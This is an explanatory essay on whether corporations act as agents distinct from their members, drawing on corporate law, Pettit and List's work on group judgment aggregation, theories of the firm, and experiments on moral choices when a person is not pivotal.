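# Corporations as power-maximising entities: whether organisations produce outcomes no member would endorse

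## What it means for a firm to do something nobody in it wants

A corporation is a legal form through which many people combine money and work in a single business. People often talk about large corporations as if they had wills of their own, saying that a company wants to grow, that it seeks power, or that it did something no one who works there would have chosen. Lawyers, economists, philosophers and organisational researchers have each examined parts of this idea, and people now apply it to the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. It combines several claims that need different evidence, and separating them takes some knowledge of how a corporation works in law and in practice.

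### The corporation in law

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, list five features of business corporations that the law provides for in virtually every economically important jurisdiction: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors. Almost all large firms in market economies use a legal form with all five.

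Legal personality means that a company can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, so its shareholders do not own its property. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, gives the example of Henry Ford, who with his family held every share of the Ford Motor Company but legally owned none of its factories. Two rules keep the company's property separate from its shareholders' property. The company's creditors have a claim on it ahead of any shareholder's personal creditors, and no shareholder can withdraw part of the assets at will. A shareholder who wants to leave usually has to find a buyer for their shares.

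Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's creditors, who can claim what the company owns but not the shareholders' houses or savings. Because shareholders can lose no more than their stake, it makes sense for them to hold small stakes in many companies and watch none of them closely.

Armour and colleagues treat the word "personality" as a convenient label for a set of rules about property, authority and lawsuits. They note that an English partnership can have the benefit of all those rules even though lawyers commonly deny that it is a legal person. A company's legal status therefore leaves open whether it is an agent in any deeper sense.

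A company can act only through people, so the law has to settle which people act for it. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, has typical rules. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the company's business or directs those who do, and every director must be a human being. Holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director, with or without cause. The Delaware Code also provides for shareholders to elect the directors at an annual meeting or by written consent. The bylaws or the board determine how officers, such as the chief executive, are chosen. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide. The board generally makes business decisions, though some major transactions also need the shareholders'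 consent.

Under the default voting rule, five directors make a quorum on a board of nine and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough. The law then treats the decision of those three people as the act of the board, in a company that may employ many thousands. It is the board's act because the directors followed the required steps, however few people liked the result.

### Who controls a large company

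Formally, shareholders choose the board and the board chooses the managers. But Means argued that in many of the largest American companies the managers had in effect come to choose the board, and could "virtually dictate their own successors". He defined control as the actual power to select the directors, and looked for who held it. At the end of 1929 the twenty largest shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad together held 2.7 per cent of its stock, and no director or officer held as much as a tenth of one per cent. A small shareholder in such a company could ignore the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote that had almost no effect, or sign the vote over to a committee that the existing management had appointed.

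Means classified the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies on this basis. Management controlled 44 per cent of them, which held 58 per cent of the group's combined wealth. Holders of half or more of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and admitted that many of his percentages rested on "careful guesses".

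The figures became famous through *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which he wrote with the lawyer Adolf Berle. Berle and Means compared the investor to the factory worker. Just as the worker had surrendered the direction of his labour to an employer, they argued, the investor had surrendered his wealth to whoever controlled the corporation, and might now receive only "the wages of capital".

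Later research weakened the thesis somewhat. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, point out that only 21 of the companies in the management-controlled group met the book's own clear test, that no shareholder held 20 per cent or more of the votes. For the others, Berle and Means either presumed management control or inferred it because the main shareholder was itself a management-controlled company. The count also depends on how control is defined. A federal inquiry found no centre of control in just 61 of the 200 largest companies of 1938, while the economist Robert Larner, using different criteria, found none in 169 of the 200 largest of 1963. Cheffins and Bank conclude that the United States never saw a wholesale separation of ownership from control, but that the idea remains a valid starting point.

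Even in its strong form, the separation of ownership and control is a finding about which people get their way. A chief executive who buys other companies to enlarge his own domain, at the shareholders' expense, is doing what he wants. Armour and colleagues identify three conflicts that run through corporate law: between managers and shareholders, between controlling and other shareholders, and between shareholders and outside parties such as creditors and employees. Each sets one group's wishes against another's, so none is a case of a company doing what nobody wants.

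### Three claims in one saying

The different ideas are easily conflated, as an essay by a computer scientist shows. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) argued that large corporations are intelligent agents, distinct from even their most powerful members, and gave Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as an example. He added that selection among companies produces a drive to survive, that internal checks stop even a founder or chief executive from changing a company's priorities much, and that increasing "shareholder value" really means increasing the company's assets and so its power.

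This section distinguishes three claims. The *agency claim* is that a firm is a group agent, meaning an organisation that forms its own beliefs and goals and acts on them reasonably consistently. The *non-endorsement claim* is that a firm produces outcomes that its members do not endorse. A member is anyone who takes part in the firm's decisions or work, whether as an employee, manager, director or shareholder. The *power claim* is that a firm maximises its control over resources and over what others can do. This control can be used for many different ends.

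The Apple story is relevant at most to agency, since it shows that the company and its founder were not the same thing. It does not support the claim that firms produce outcomes no member would endorse. By Kuipers's own account, the dismissal can be seen as the outcome of a political process among senior managers, and the winners of that process presumably wanted Jobs gone.

Each claim can hold while the other two fail. Imagine a ferry company run in three different ways:

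- Its directors vote on every large question and have kept to one coherent policy for twenty years. They pay out the profits, refuse to open a second route, and have the support of staff and shareholders alike. If any firm is a group agent, this one is, but its members endorse what it does and it seeks no extra power.
- Its ticket office sells more places than the dock crew can board, because neither has the other's figures and no one is in charge of both. Boats leave late and passengers drift away. Everyone in the company would rather sell fewer tickets. Here the members reject the outcome, though the company has no coherent goal and is losing what power it had.
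- Its founder owns every share and takes every decision herself. She buys up rival routes and landing rights because she wants to dominate the coast, and her staff share the ambition. The company piles up power, with the full approval of its members, as the instrument of one person.

Evidence for one of the claims is therefore not evidence for the others. Even if firms were proven to be agents, their members might not dislike the results. Similarly, a list of regretted disasters would not show that any person or firm had been pursuing power.

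### Grades of non-endorsement

"Nobody endorsed it" can mean three things. In the weakest sense, the result is an *unintended outcome* of the firm's activity, one that no member aimed at. In a stronger sense, it is a *conditionally accepted outcome*, which each member would reject if the choice were theirs alone but goes along with given what the others do. In the strongest sense, it is a *unanimously rejected outcome*, which every member, knowing the facts, ranks below the same alternative that the firm could have chosen. If the alternative could differ from member to member, nearly every compromise would count as unanimously rejected.

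Suppose three directors have to pick a site for a new plant. Each has a different favourite, but all of them rank the same fourth site second, so they choose that one. Each director would have built elsewhere if deciding alone, so the result is conditionally accepted. But no other site would suit all three better, because moving the plant to one director's favourite would leave the other two with a site they like less. Most collective decisions are somewhat like this, and they usually involve no wrongdoing.

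A lay-off that the board wants and the staff oppose fits none of the grades, because some members aimed at it and prefer it to the alternatives. It may be harsh or unjust, but the complaint is against the directors who chose it, and saying that "the company" did it can obscure who made the decision.

A leak from a chemical plant is an unintended outcome if no member of the firm aimed at it. Whether it is also unanimously rejected depends on what the firm could have done. If a cheap inspection would have caught the faulty valve, and every member would have approved the cost, then the leak was unanimously rejected. If the only protection was to close the plant, and the members would have kept it running at those odds, then they accepted the risk and the leak was not unanimously rejected. Everybody rejects every accident in hindsight, so the strongest grade is informative only if "knowing the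 facts" means knowing the risks at the time of the choice.

A price war is harder to classify. Suppose two firms each earn 10 million when both keep prices high. If one cuts its price, it earns 14 million and the other earns nothing; if both cut, each earns 3 million. Each firm earns more by cutting whatever its rival does (14 million rather than 10 million, or 3 million rather than nothing), so both cut, and everyone in both firms regrets the result. Yet the members of each firm would cut again, taking the rival's price as given. They conditionally accept the outcome and do not unanimously reject it in the strict sense, because neither firm could keep both prices high by itself.

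### Outcomes, procedures and outsiders

All three grades concern outcomes, and people can endorse a procedure without endorsing its outcome. A director who loses a vote five to four may think the decision foolish and still think the company should carry it out. A shareholder who buys stock in a Delaware company accepts that a board will run it, but need not approve of everything the board does. Conversely, staff may welcome a pay rise that a chief executive pushed through without the board's knowledge and still object to how he did it. So showing that everyone agreed to the rules does not refute the claim that everyone disliked the result. Their agreement may still affect who is responsible, since people have less reason to complain about rules they could have changed and did not.

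Whether a firm harms outsiders is a separate question from whether its members endorse what it does. A lender may trap its customers in fees while its staff, directors and shareholders are all content with the income. In the price war, the members regret the outcome while their customers enjoy cheaper goods. The distinction affects the remedy. Giving employees a stronger voice might stop a harm that they already reject, but it would do little about one they approve of, where the pressure would have to come from customers, courts or regulators.

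### Whose endorsement, and against what alternative

Whether the non-endorsement claim is true depends on who counts as a member. The directors unanimously support the lay-off, but the staff may unanimously reject it, and if both groups count, the members disagree. The size of the group also matters, because a single member who favours an outcome defeats the claim that all reject it, and among the hundreds of thousands of shareholders in a large listed company there will nearly always be one. For companies of that size, the strongest grade of the claim can be tested only for a named group, such as the directors or the research staff.

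What else the firm could realistically have done matters just as much. Employees who oppose a lay-off when the alternative is a smaller dividend might accept it when the alternative is bankruptcy. Managers sometimes claim that they have only one option because the law obliges them to maximise profit. The case usually cited for this is *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan decision which held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. Kuipers, drawing on legal scholars who dispute the common reading, concludes that a continuing company may lawfully weigh the interests of employees, customers, the community and the environment, so long as it can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests. This gives a board wide discretion, since it can argue that many different decisions serve those interests. That discretion narrows sharply when a sale of the company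 becomes inevitable. Kuipers recounts that in the 1986 *Revlon* decision, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the board must then get the highest price for the shareholders.

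## Whether a firm is an agent apart from its people

If a firm is a group agent, its judgments should sometimes differ from those of the people in it. Philosophers who defend group agency often begin with a small example of this. The best-known version comes from Philip Pettit and concerns an employee-owned company.

### The discursive dilemma

In the example, which Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, sets out in full, three employee-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise so that the company can buy a guard against electrocution. They agree beforehand that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and each of them can bear the loss of pay. After discussion, they hold these views:

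| Member | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three members rejects a different premise and, reasoning correctly, rejects the proposal to give up the pay rise. If they vote on the proposal itself, it fails 3 to 0. If a chairperson instead takes a show of hands on each premise and derives the decision from the results, every premise passes 2 to 1 and the company gives up the pay rise, which no member supports. If they vote on the three premises and the proposal, the company accepts every reason for the proposal but still rejects it.

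A group that follows its members' votes on every question risks contradicting itself, while one that keeps its views consistent must sometimes overrule its members. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found the pattern in courts. In a panel of three judges, two may hold that there was a valid contract and two that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only one holds both and finds the defendant liable.

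All three members reject the pay sacrifice, but an outcome counts as unanimously rejected only if members would reject it knowing the facts, and these three disagree about the facts. If the danger is serious, the device works and everyone can bear the loss, each of them would vote for the device once they knew this. The vote on the premises would then have given them the decision they would have made with better information. All three would still reject the sacrifice, knowing the facts, only if one of the premises is false.

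Members can also have good reason to vote on the premises. Suppose that each employee answers each question correctly four times in five, independently of the others, and that all three premises are true. Majorities get all three right about 72 per cent of the time, while a direct majority vote on the sacrifice gives the right answer only 52 per cent of the time. If exactly one premise is false, the direct vote is right slightly more often, about 96 per cent of the time compared with 92 per cent for voting on the premises. A sensible group could therefore choose a procedure that occasionally produces a decision every member dislikes.

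### Separate votes on separate issues

The discursive dilemma depends on logical links between the questions, but a related paradox can arise without them. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) examines ballots on which people vote separately on several issues. In one of its examples, with yes (Y) and no (N) in place of party labels, 13 people vote on three issues. One person votes for each of YYY, YYN, YNY and NYY, and three people vote for each of YNN, NYN and NNY. "No" wins every issue by 7 to 6, so the overall result is NNN, the only one of the eight combinations that nobody voted for.

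Brams and colleagues caution that the voters might not prefer any other combination to NNN, since the example shows only that it was nobody's first choice. Nine of the 13 voters got their way on two of the three issues and may be content with that.

The result can be worse when people care about how the issues combine. Three directors might vote separately on three proposed plants, each supporting a different one and opposing the other two. Every proposal then fails 2 to 1, and the company builds nothing. If each director would rather have any one of the plants than none, all three prefer the first plant to this result, so the result is unanimously rejected in the strict sense. Yet nothing in the case suggests that the company has a will of its own. The directors voted separately on plants they cared about in combination, and they could fix the problem by voting on packages if someone noticed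 it. Reordering the agenda is a less reliable fix. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) showed that when people vote strategically on one issue after another, changing the order of the issues cannot completely prevent such paradoxes.

### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting might simply be a poor way to combine judgments. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, asked whether any other rule could do better. They considered rules that take each member's yes-or-no judgments on a set of linked propositions and produce a set of judgments for the group. They assumed that each member's own judgments are complete (the member takes a view on every proposition), consistent (the member never accepts both a proposition and its denial) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept). They wanted the group's judgments to have the same three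 properties, and they wanted the rule to meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which set of views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit proved that no rule can do all this. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

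The main idea of the proof can be shown with three people and two propositions, P and Q. One person accepts both, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" then have two supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat equally supported propositions alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because "P and Q" follows from P and Q. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected the denial. But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has rejected P. To extend the proof to any larger odd number, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both propositions and one who accepts neither. For even numbers, the problem comes from a tie between "P and Q" and its denial.

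Many groups do reach consistent decisions, so they must be giving something up. They could give up universal domain by relying on members' views being similar enough in structure. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox cannot arise if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the group the views of the person in the middle. Directors who differ only in how much risk they will tolerate might line up in this way.

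A group can also give up anonymity and let one person, or a few, decide. List and Pettit thought many corporate bodies do this implicitly, because their directors have the authority to keep the body's position coherent unless shareholders revolt.

Voting on the premises gives up systematicity, since the group votes on some propositions and derives its view on the others. This works only if members agree on which propositions to treat as premises, and they may not. An employee who is certain that the pay cut is wrong may reason backwards and conclude that one of the premises is false.

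Finally, a group can give up completeness and take a position only when support is very strong. With *k* propositions on the agenda, requiring a share of the votes greater than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. The workplace agenda has four propositions, so each would need more than three-quarters of the votes. That means seven votes on a board of nine and all three votes among the employees, who would therefore reject the pay sacrifice and take no view on any of the reasons for it. Such a group may often be unable to decide. List and Pettit also considered groups that accept contradictions or ignore what follows from their own views, but they thought such judgments too irrational to guide action.

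### From voting rules to a group agent

The theorem is about voting rules and does not by itself show that any group is an agent. Pettit adds an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People who pursue a common purpose must form shared judgments about how to pursue it.
2. Over time, they build up a record of these judgments.
3. Earlier judgments limit what the group can consistently decide later.
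4. Majority votes will therefore sometimes conflict with the record, even if every member is consistent.
5. A group that tolerates such conflicts can neither pursue its purpose effectively nor persuade others that it is doing so.
6. It must therefore sometimes put consistency ahead of what its members now think.
7. Anything that keeps its judgments and intentions reasonably consistent over time, and acts on them, is an agent.
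8. A group of this kind does so, and its judgments can conflict with those of all its members, so it is an agent distinct from them.

Pettit uses a political party to show how a group's votes can conflict with its earlier decisions. In March the party votes not to raise taxes, in June it votes to spend more on defence, and in September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member opposes higher taxes, supports more defence spending and would cut the rest. Another opposes higher taxes and would cut defence to spend more elsewhere. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is coherent, but the majority opposes higher taxes while supporting more spending on both defence and everything else. This can happen even if the members share no reasons, as long as they vote on connected questions at different times.

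Pettit claims only a limited kind of agency for groups. His group agents have no perception, memory or feeling of their own, and he calls them "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". He also accepts that a group's judgments cannot change unless something changes in its members or in the relations between them. List and Pettit developed the position in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts when the two do not match. In the book, the members' views across a whole set of questions determine the group's view on each one. In the workplace example, the members' votes on the premises determine whether the group accepts the sacrifice, regardless of what they think about the sacrifice itself.

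This test does not depend on what an agent is made of, so software could pass it too. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List pointed out that companies and AI systems can both be goal-directed agents that are not human. He tentatively argued that some AI systems, like some corporations, might qualify as responsible moral agents. This parallel does not imply that companies and AI systems behave alike.

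Tuomela objects that the members, or at least some individuals, still choose the group's decision procedure. This limits the group's independence, but choosing a procedure is not the same as choosing each result. Someone who joins a firm thirty years after its founding also had no part in choosing the procedure. Pettit answers that people can endorse a procedure passively, by having the power to leave or object and not using it. This endorsement is weak for an employee who badly needs the job.

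The philosopher Peter French had earlier reached a similar conclusion without relying on votes. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), he argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure. It consists of an organisational chart showing who decides what, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's, including whether it fits established policy. French imagined three Gulf Oil executives deciding whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Each may vote in favour for private reasons, but if they follow the company's procedures and the decision fits its policy, French holds that the company has joined for reasons of its own.

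French's account suits hierarchical companies better than the workplace vote does, because it requires no disagreement between the company and its members. But it is also easier to satisfy. Delaware law already treats the votes of three directors as the act of a nine-member board. Such a rule determines how to classify a decision, but showing that the company has reasons in the sense that a person does requires a further argument. In *The free will of corporations*, Hess (2014) answers critics who call corporations mere puppets of outside forces by arguing that some corporations act from their own motives and commitments, and so qualify as moral agents.

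### The case for individuals

The philosopher Anthony Quinton defended the simplest individualist view, that to say a group believes something is to say that all or most of its members do. The workplace example refutes this view, since the group can decide in favour of the sacrifice while every member is against it. A better individualist view is that the decision consisted only of three people accepting a rule and casting votes that led to a "yes" under it. Pettit agrees, but he and the individualists disagree about whether such a pattern of individual actions amounts to an additional agent.

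The most influential statement of the individualist view is *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. They described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals, including managers, workers, investors, suppliers and customers. In their view, a firm's behaviour results from these individuals pursuing their own aims, much as a market price results from many separate trades. Jensen and Meckling considered it as mistaken to attribute intentions to a firm as to the wheat market.

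Their theory also predicts that an owner-manager will tend to spend more on things like an expensive office after selling some of her shares. While she holds all the shares, she bears the full cost of the office. If she sells 40 per cent of them, each dollar she spends on it costs her only 60 cents. The theory explains the change in the firm's behaviour by her incentives, without attributing beliefs or goals to the firm. It is also compatible with the claim that organisations produce outcomes no member would endorse, since markets too produce outcomes that nobody wants.

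The comparison with a market leaves out how firms handle their own past decisions. Pettit contrasts a political party with the general public. Opinion polls may show that the public wants lower taxes and more spending on everything, but nobody can reasonably accuse it of inconsistency, because it has no way to reconcile its views. A party can reconcile its views, and so can a company, whose managers consult earlier decisions and defend or openly revise them. Jensen and Meckling can explain much of this by the cost of breaking contracts. Their approach less easily explains why managers follow an old policy that no outsider could enforce.

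In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March treated the firm as a coalition of people with conflicting goals, who bargain over what the firm will do and rarely settle their conflicts completely. The sales department may want many product varieties and fast delivery, while the production department wants long, uninterrupted runs of a few products. Managers deal with one demand at a time and use spare resources to keep everyone sufficiently satisfied, so a firm can pursue incompatible goals for years.

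This challenges step 5 of Pettit's argument, that a group cannot function if it tolerates inconsistency. Pettit allows that groups may sometimes tolerate a contradiction, but doubts that they could do so generally and remain effective or credible. The same company may be strict about repaying its debts and incoherent about which products to sell. Group agency is therefore best understood as a matter of degree, which can vary between firms and between parts of one firm's business. A large company may also contain departments that are better candidates for agency than the company as a whole.

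Other individualists argue from the nature of action. In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), Manuel Velasquez held that an intentional act requires someone who both forms the intention and carries it out with their own body. Only a company's members have bodies to move, and they move them with intentions of their own. Pettit replies that in the workplace case the group's intention comes first. The employees form the intention to give up the pay rise only after the votes on the premises settle the matter, and only because the group has decided. However, they already intended to follow the voting procedure, so individual intentions were involved from the start.

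Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, offers an account of what people are talking about when they attribute actions to a company. He analyses positions in a company as roles that exist because people collectively accept them. The people who hold these roles fill them by acting intentionally. A treasurer has the power to sign for the company because others recognise the role, but a person must decide to sign. On this kind of account, "the company borrowed the money" is a useful summary of what many people did in their roles, and it does not commit the speaker to believing in a corporate mind.

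### A new staff and a staff of one

Firms often outlive everyone who worked for them at the start. Suppose a shipping company replaces all its employees, managers, directors and shareholders over thirty years and never borrows money in that time. Pettit and French can say that one agent has kept to one policy. Ludwig discusses the idea that a company's agency seems independent of the "successive waves of people" who fill its roles. An individualist can answer that each new treasurer learned what the role required and chose to do it. Languages and games also outlive the people who use them, and nobody takes that as evidence that they have minds.

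Continuity alone does not settle the question, partly because companies choose whom to hire. If the shipping company hired only people who disliked debt, each generation did what it wanted. The case for a separate agent is stronger if the newcomers would have preferred to borrow but refrained because of the company's earlier decisions. Even then, an individualist could say the newcomers were deferring to their predecessors.

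If everyone at a company left overnight with the files and strangers filled the offices the next morning, it would still legally be the same company, with the same ships and the same debts. But its policies would have no influence on the strangers until they learned of them. A company can therefore keep its legal personality after losing whatever made it a group agent, which depended on people passing on records and habits.

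A consultancy whose only shareholder is also its only director and does all its work is at the other extreme. The law treats her and the company as separate persons, but List and Pettit's theorem does not apply, because it requires at least two people. If she keeps formal minutes and refuses herself a loan because the company cannot afford it, she is reasoning on the company's behalf, as a trustee might on behalf of a child. Pettit gives priority in such cases to the human being, who decides whether to act in her own name or the organisation's. There is therefore little reason to count the consultancy as an agent in addition to its owner.

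If one person, such as a founder, has the final say in a large company and their judgments always become the company's, the company can be perfectly consistent. But it will never do anything that nobody in it endorses, because that person endorses all of it. Such a company can still be a group agent as Pettit now describes it, since *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) allows a group to act under the guidance of an authorised spokesperson, with its members' acquiescence.

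### How often the paradoxes arise

Real boards seldom work like the three employee-owners. Directors usually vote on a proposal as a whole, though their reasons may differ, and they can reconsider a decision they regret. If the three employees found that they all opposed the pay cut, nothing in the example would stop them from voting again.

Pettit accepts that many groups never vote on shared premises and that their members rarely have equal votes. He replies that groups still accumulate commitments, and that a group that dropped them whenever they became inconvenient would lose all credibility. This is a good argument for why groups stay consistent, since a company that has promised a lender not to sell a factory may have to keep the factory after most directors have changed their minds. But it gives less support to the idea that companies do what *nobody* wants. In the political party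 example, keeping to the earlier votes means not increasing other spending, an outcome that two members dislike but the third supports.

Everyone can reject the conclusion while a majority accepts each premise only if there are at least three premises. Each person must reject at least one premise, so there must be at least as many "no" votes as people, and two premises that each win a majority have fewer than that between them. Even with three premises, the pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. If three people answered three questions by tossing coins, only 6 of the 512 possible sets of answers, or about 1.2 per cent, would match the workplace example. A milder conflict, in which two premises pass but a majority rejects the conclusion, would arise in 6 of 64 cases for three people, or about 9 per cent, and in close to a quarter of cases for very large groups. Real opinions are not random,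 so these figures are only a benchmark. When members' views line up along one dimension, as in List's result, neither pattern can occur.

Brams and colleagues looked for their paradox in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions. No voter had chosen the combination that won in the county. But there are about 268 million ways to vote yes or no on 28 propositions, so most combinations were bound to have no supporters. The result for three related proposals on the same ballot, all for environmental bonds, is more informative. The winning combination approved two and rejected one, and fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen it. About a quarter had voted for all three, and another quarter against all three.

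Brams and colleagues found a similar split in Congress. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. The results from elections were more mixed. In 1980 voters chose a Republican president and Senate and a Democratic House, but that combination ranked only fourth of the eight possible when the researchers counted results by congressional district. In 1976 the winning combination was also the most common. They then compared the presidential vote with the Senate or House vote in five elections, and the winning pair ranked first in eight of the ten comparisons and second in the other two. Because they usually lacked individual ballots, they treated whole districts or states as single voters, which probably hid some of the mixed voting.

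These cases concern separate votes rather than the discursive dilemma, and none comes from a company. The closest corporate parallel is a firm that divides its decisions among committees, with one approving spending, another setting pay and a third setting limits on risk. Each committee can get the decision it wants without anyone voting on the combination. Unlike the voters of Los Angeles County, the members of those committees can meet, compare their decisions and change them.

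## When no single refusal would change the result

Members who discuss a decision can discover that none of them wanted it. They may still go along with an outcome they dislike, because each expects it to happen whatever they do. A person is *pivotal* if their choice would change the outcome, given what everyone else does. Someone who is not pivotal can use the *replacement argument*, "if I do not do it, someone else will", as a reason for taking part or as an excuse afterwards.

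Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of Enron from 1998 to 2001, went to prison after helping to hide the company's losses. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives his remark as an example of this argument in companies.

The argument rests on a prediction, which may be wrong. Enron might have needed months to find someone else willing to do what Fastow did, and his departure might have alarmed investors. A person who cannot stop a project may still be able to delay it or make it less harmful. Some people go further and predict that refusing would make things worse. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that other Western countries would soon take over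 the trade, with fewer scruples. He may have been right, but sellers have an interest in believing this about their rivals.

### Mice and money

Falk and colleagues tested whether people behave worse when their own choice is unlikely to decide the outcome. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, and 124 decided alone. Each could take 10 euros and have the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse, or take nothing and let the mouse live out its two years or so in good conditions. The other 128 people faced the same choice in groups of eight and could not communicate. Anyone who agreed to the killing received 10 euros, whatever the others did, but a single agreement was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice.

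Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent agreed. In the groups 58.6 per cent agreed, and every mouse died.

The mice were left over from breeding for animal research, and laboratories commonly gas such animals. The experiment therefore saved some mice that would otherwise have died, but participants learned this only afterwards. When they chose, they had no reason to think the mice would die anyway, unless another participant agreed to have them killed.

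The death of every mouse makes the change in behaviour look larger than it was. Because one agreement was enough to kill a group's mice, more than 99 per cent of groups would have lost theirs even if people in groups had agreed at the same 46 per cent rate as people alone. The share of people who agreed rose by 12.6 percentage points, and with samples of this size a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 25 points. But people in groups were deciding about eight lives instead of one, which should have made them more reluctant, so Falk and colleagues think the comparison understates the effect of being less pivotal.

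They also asked the people in groups to estimate the chance that all seven others had refused, in which case their own choice would decide the result. People who thought this chance was small agreed far more often.

### The arithmetic of not being pivotal

Falk and colleagues describe the choice with a simple rule. Let the value of 10 euros be 1, let *c* be the moral cost a person attaches to the death of the mice, and let *p* be their chance of being pivotal. Agreeing is worth 1 − *c*, because the mice then certainly die. Refusing is worth 0 if the person is pivotal and −*c* if someone else has agreed, so on average it is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*. Agreeing is at least as good as refusing when

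1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *c* ≤ 1/*p*.

A person who decides alone has *p* = 1 and agrees only if they value the money at least as much as avoiding the harm. In a group of eight, suppose each of the seven others agrees with probability 0.46. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.54 to the seventh power, so *p* is about 1.3 per cent, and a person will agree even if they value the mice's lives at up to about 75 times the payment. Someone who would rather lose 700 euros than see the mice die will still take the 10 euros. If the others agree as often as people in groups actually did, *p* falls to about 0.2 per cent and the limit rises to about 480 times the payment.

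The rule describes consequentialists, who judge an action by its results. Other people refuse whatever they expect the rest to do. Falk and colleagues fitted a model to participants' choices and stated beliefs, and estimated that 13.6 per cent were of this kind. Among participants who believed they had no chance of being pivotal, 17.9 per cent still refused, though some may have done so by mistake.

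The same model implies that only 8.9 per cent of people would agree to the death of eight mice if they were deciding alone, but even such a small minority can start a collapse. The table shows how many people the model estimates would agree if everyone expected the share in the first column to agree.

| Share expected to agree | Chance of being pivotal | Highest moral cost at which people agree | Share who then agree |
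|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 52% | 1.9 times the payment | 22% |
| 22% | 18% | 5.7 times | 55% |
| 55% | 0.4% | about 270 times | 86% |

When 86 per cent agree, the only people still refusing are those who would refuse in any case. Falk and colleagues likewise calculate that almost every consequentialist in a group of eight would agree once people had learned what to expect. Fewer of their participants did so, largely because they overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the result. In a group of three, expectations could also settle at a point where only 14 per cent agree.

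The result also depends on how the group combines its members' choices. Suppose that the mice die only if all eight people agree, so any one person can save them. The limit is still 1/*p*, but *p* is now the chance that all seven others agree. As agreement spreads, *p* rises, which gives people more reason to refuse. With the same estimates, agreement settles at about 71 per cent, and all eight agree in only about 7 per cent of groups. A company that needs all eight of its engineers to sign off a product works like this second version, while a company that needs any one willing engineer works like the original experiment.

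How people are paid also matters. In the experiment, people who refused lost 10 euros whether or not their refusal saved the mice. If everyone in the group had instead received 10 euros whenever the mice died, a refusal would have cost money only when it saved the mice. The chance of being pivotal would then affect the gain and the harm equally, and a consequentialist would agree only if *c* were at most 1, just as when deciding alone. An employee's salary resembles the payment in the experiment, because someone who resigns in protest loses it even if the project continues.

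### Donations, repetition and taking turns

Falk and colleagues repeated the test with a choice between keeping 10 euros and giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. Another 120 people decided in groups of eight, and each group's donation of 120 euros went ahead only if nobody kept the money. In the groups, 58.3 per cent of people kept it, and no group's donation went ahead. The gap was larger than in the mouse experiment, and the statistical evidence for it was stronger.

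The experimenters then surprised participants with a second round. People in groups, who had just learned that someone had blocked their donation, kept the money 12.5 percentage points more often than in the first round. Among people who decided alone, the increase was less than one point. People therefore became more selfish with repetition only when they had also learned how little their own choice mattered.

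Participants might have understated their chances of being pivotal to excuse what they had already done. To check this, the researchers paid 87 uninvolved people for accurate estimates of those chances. On average, these estimates did not differ significantly from the participants' own, so self-serving beliefs probably do not explain much of the result.

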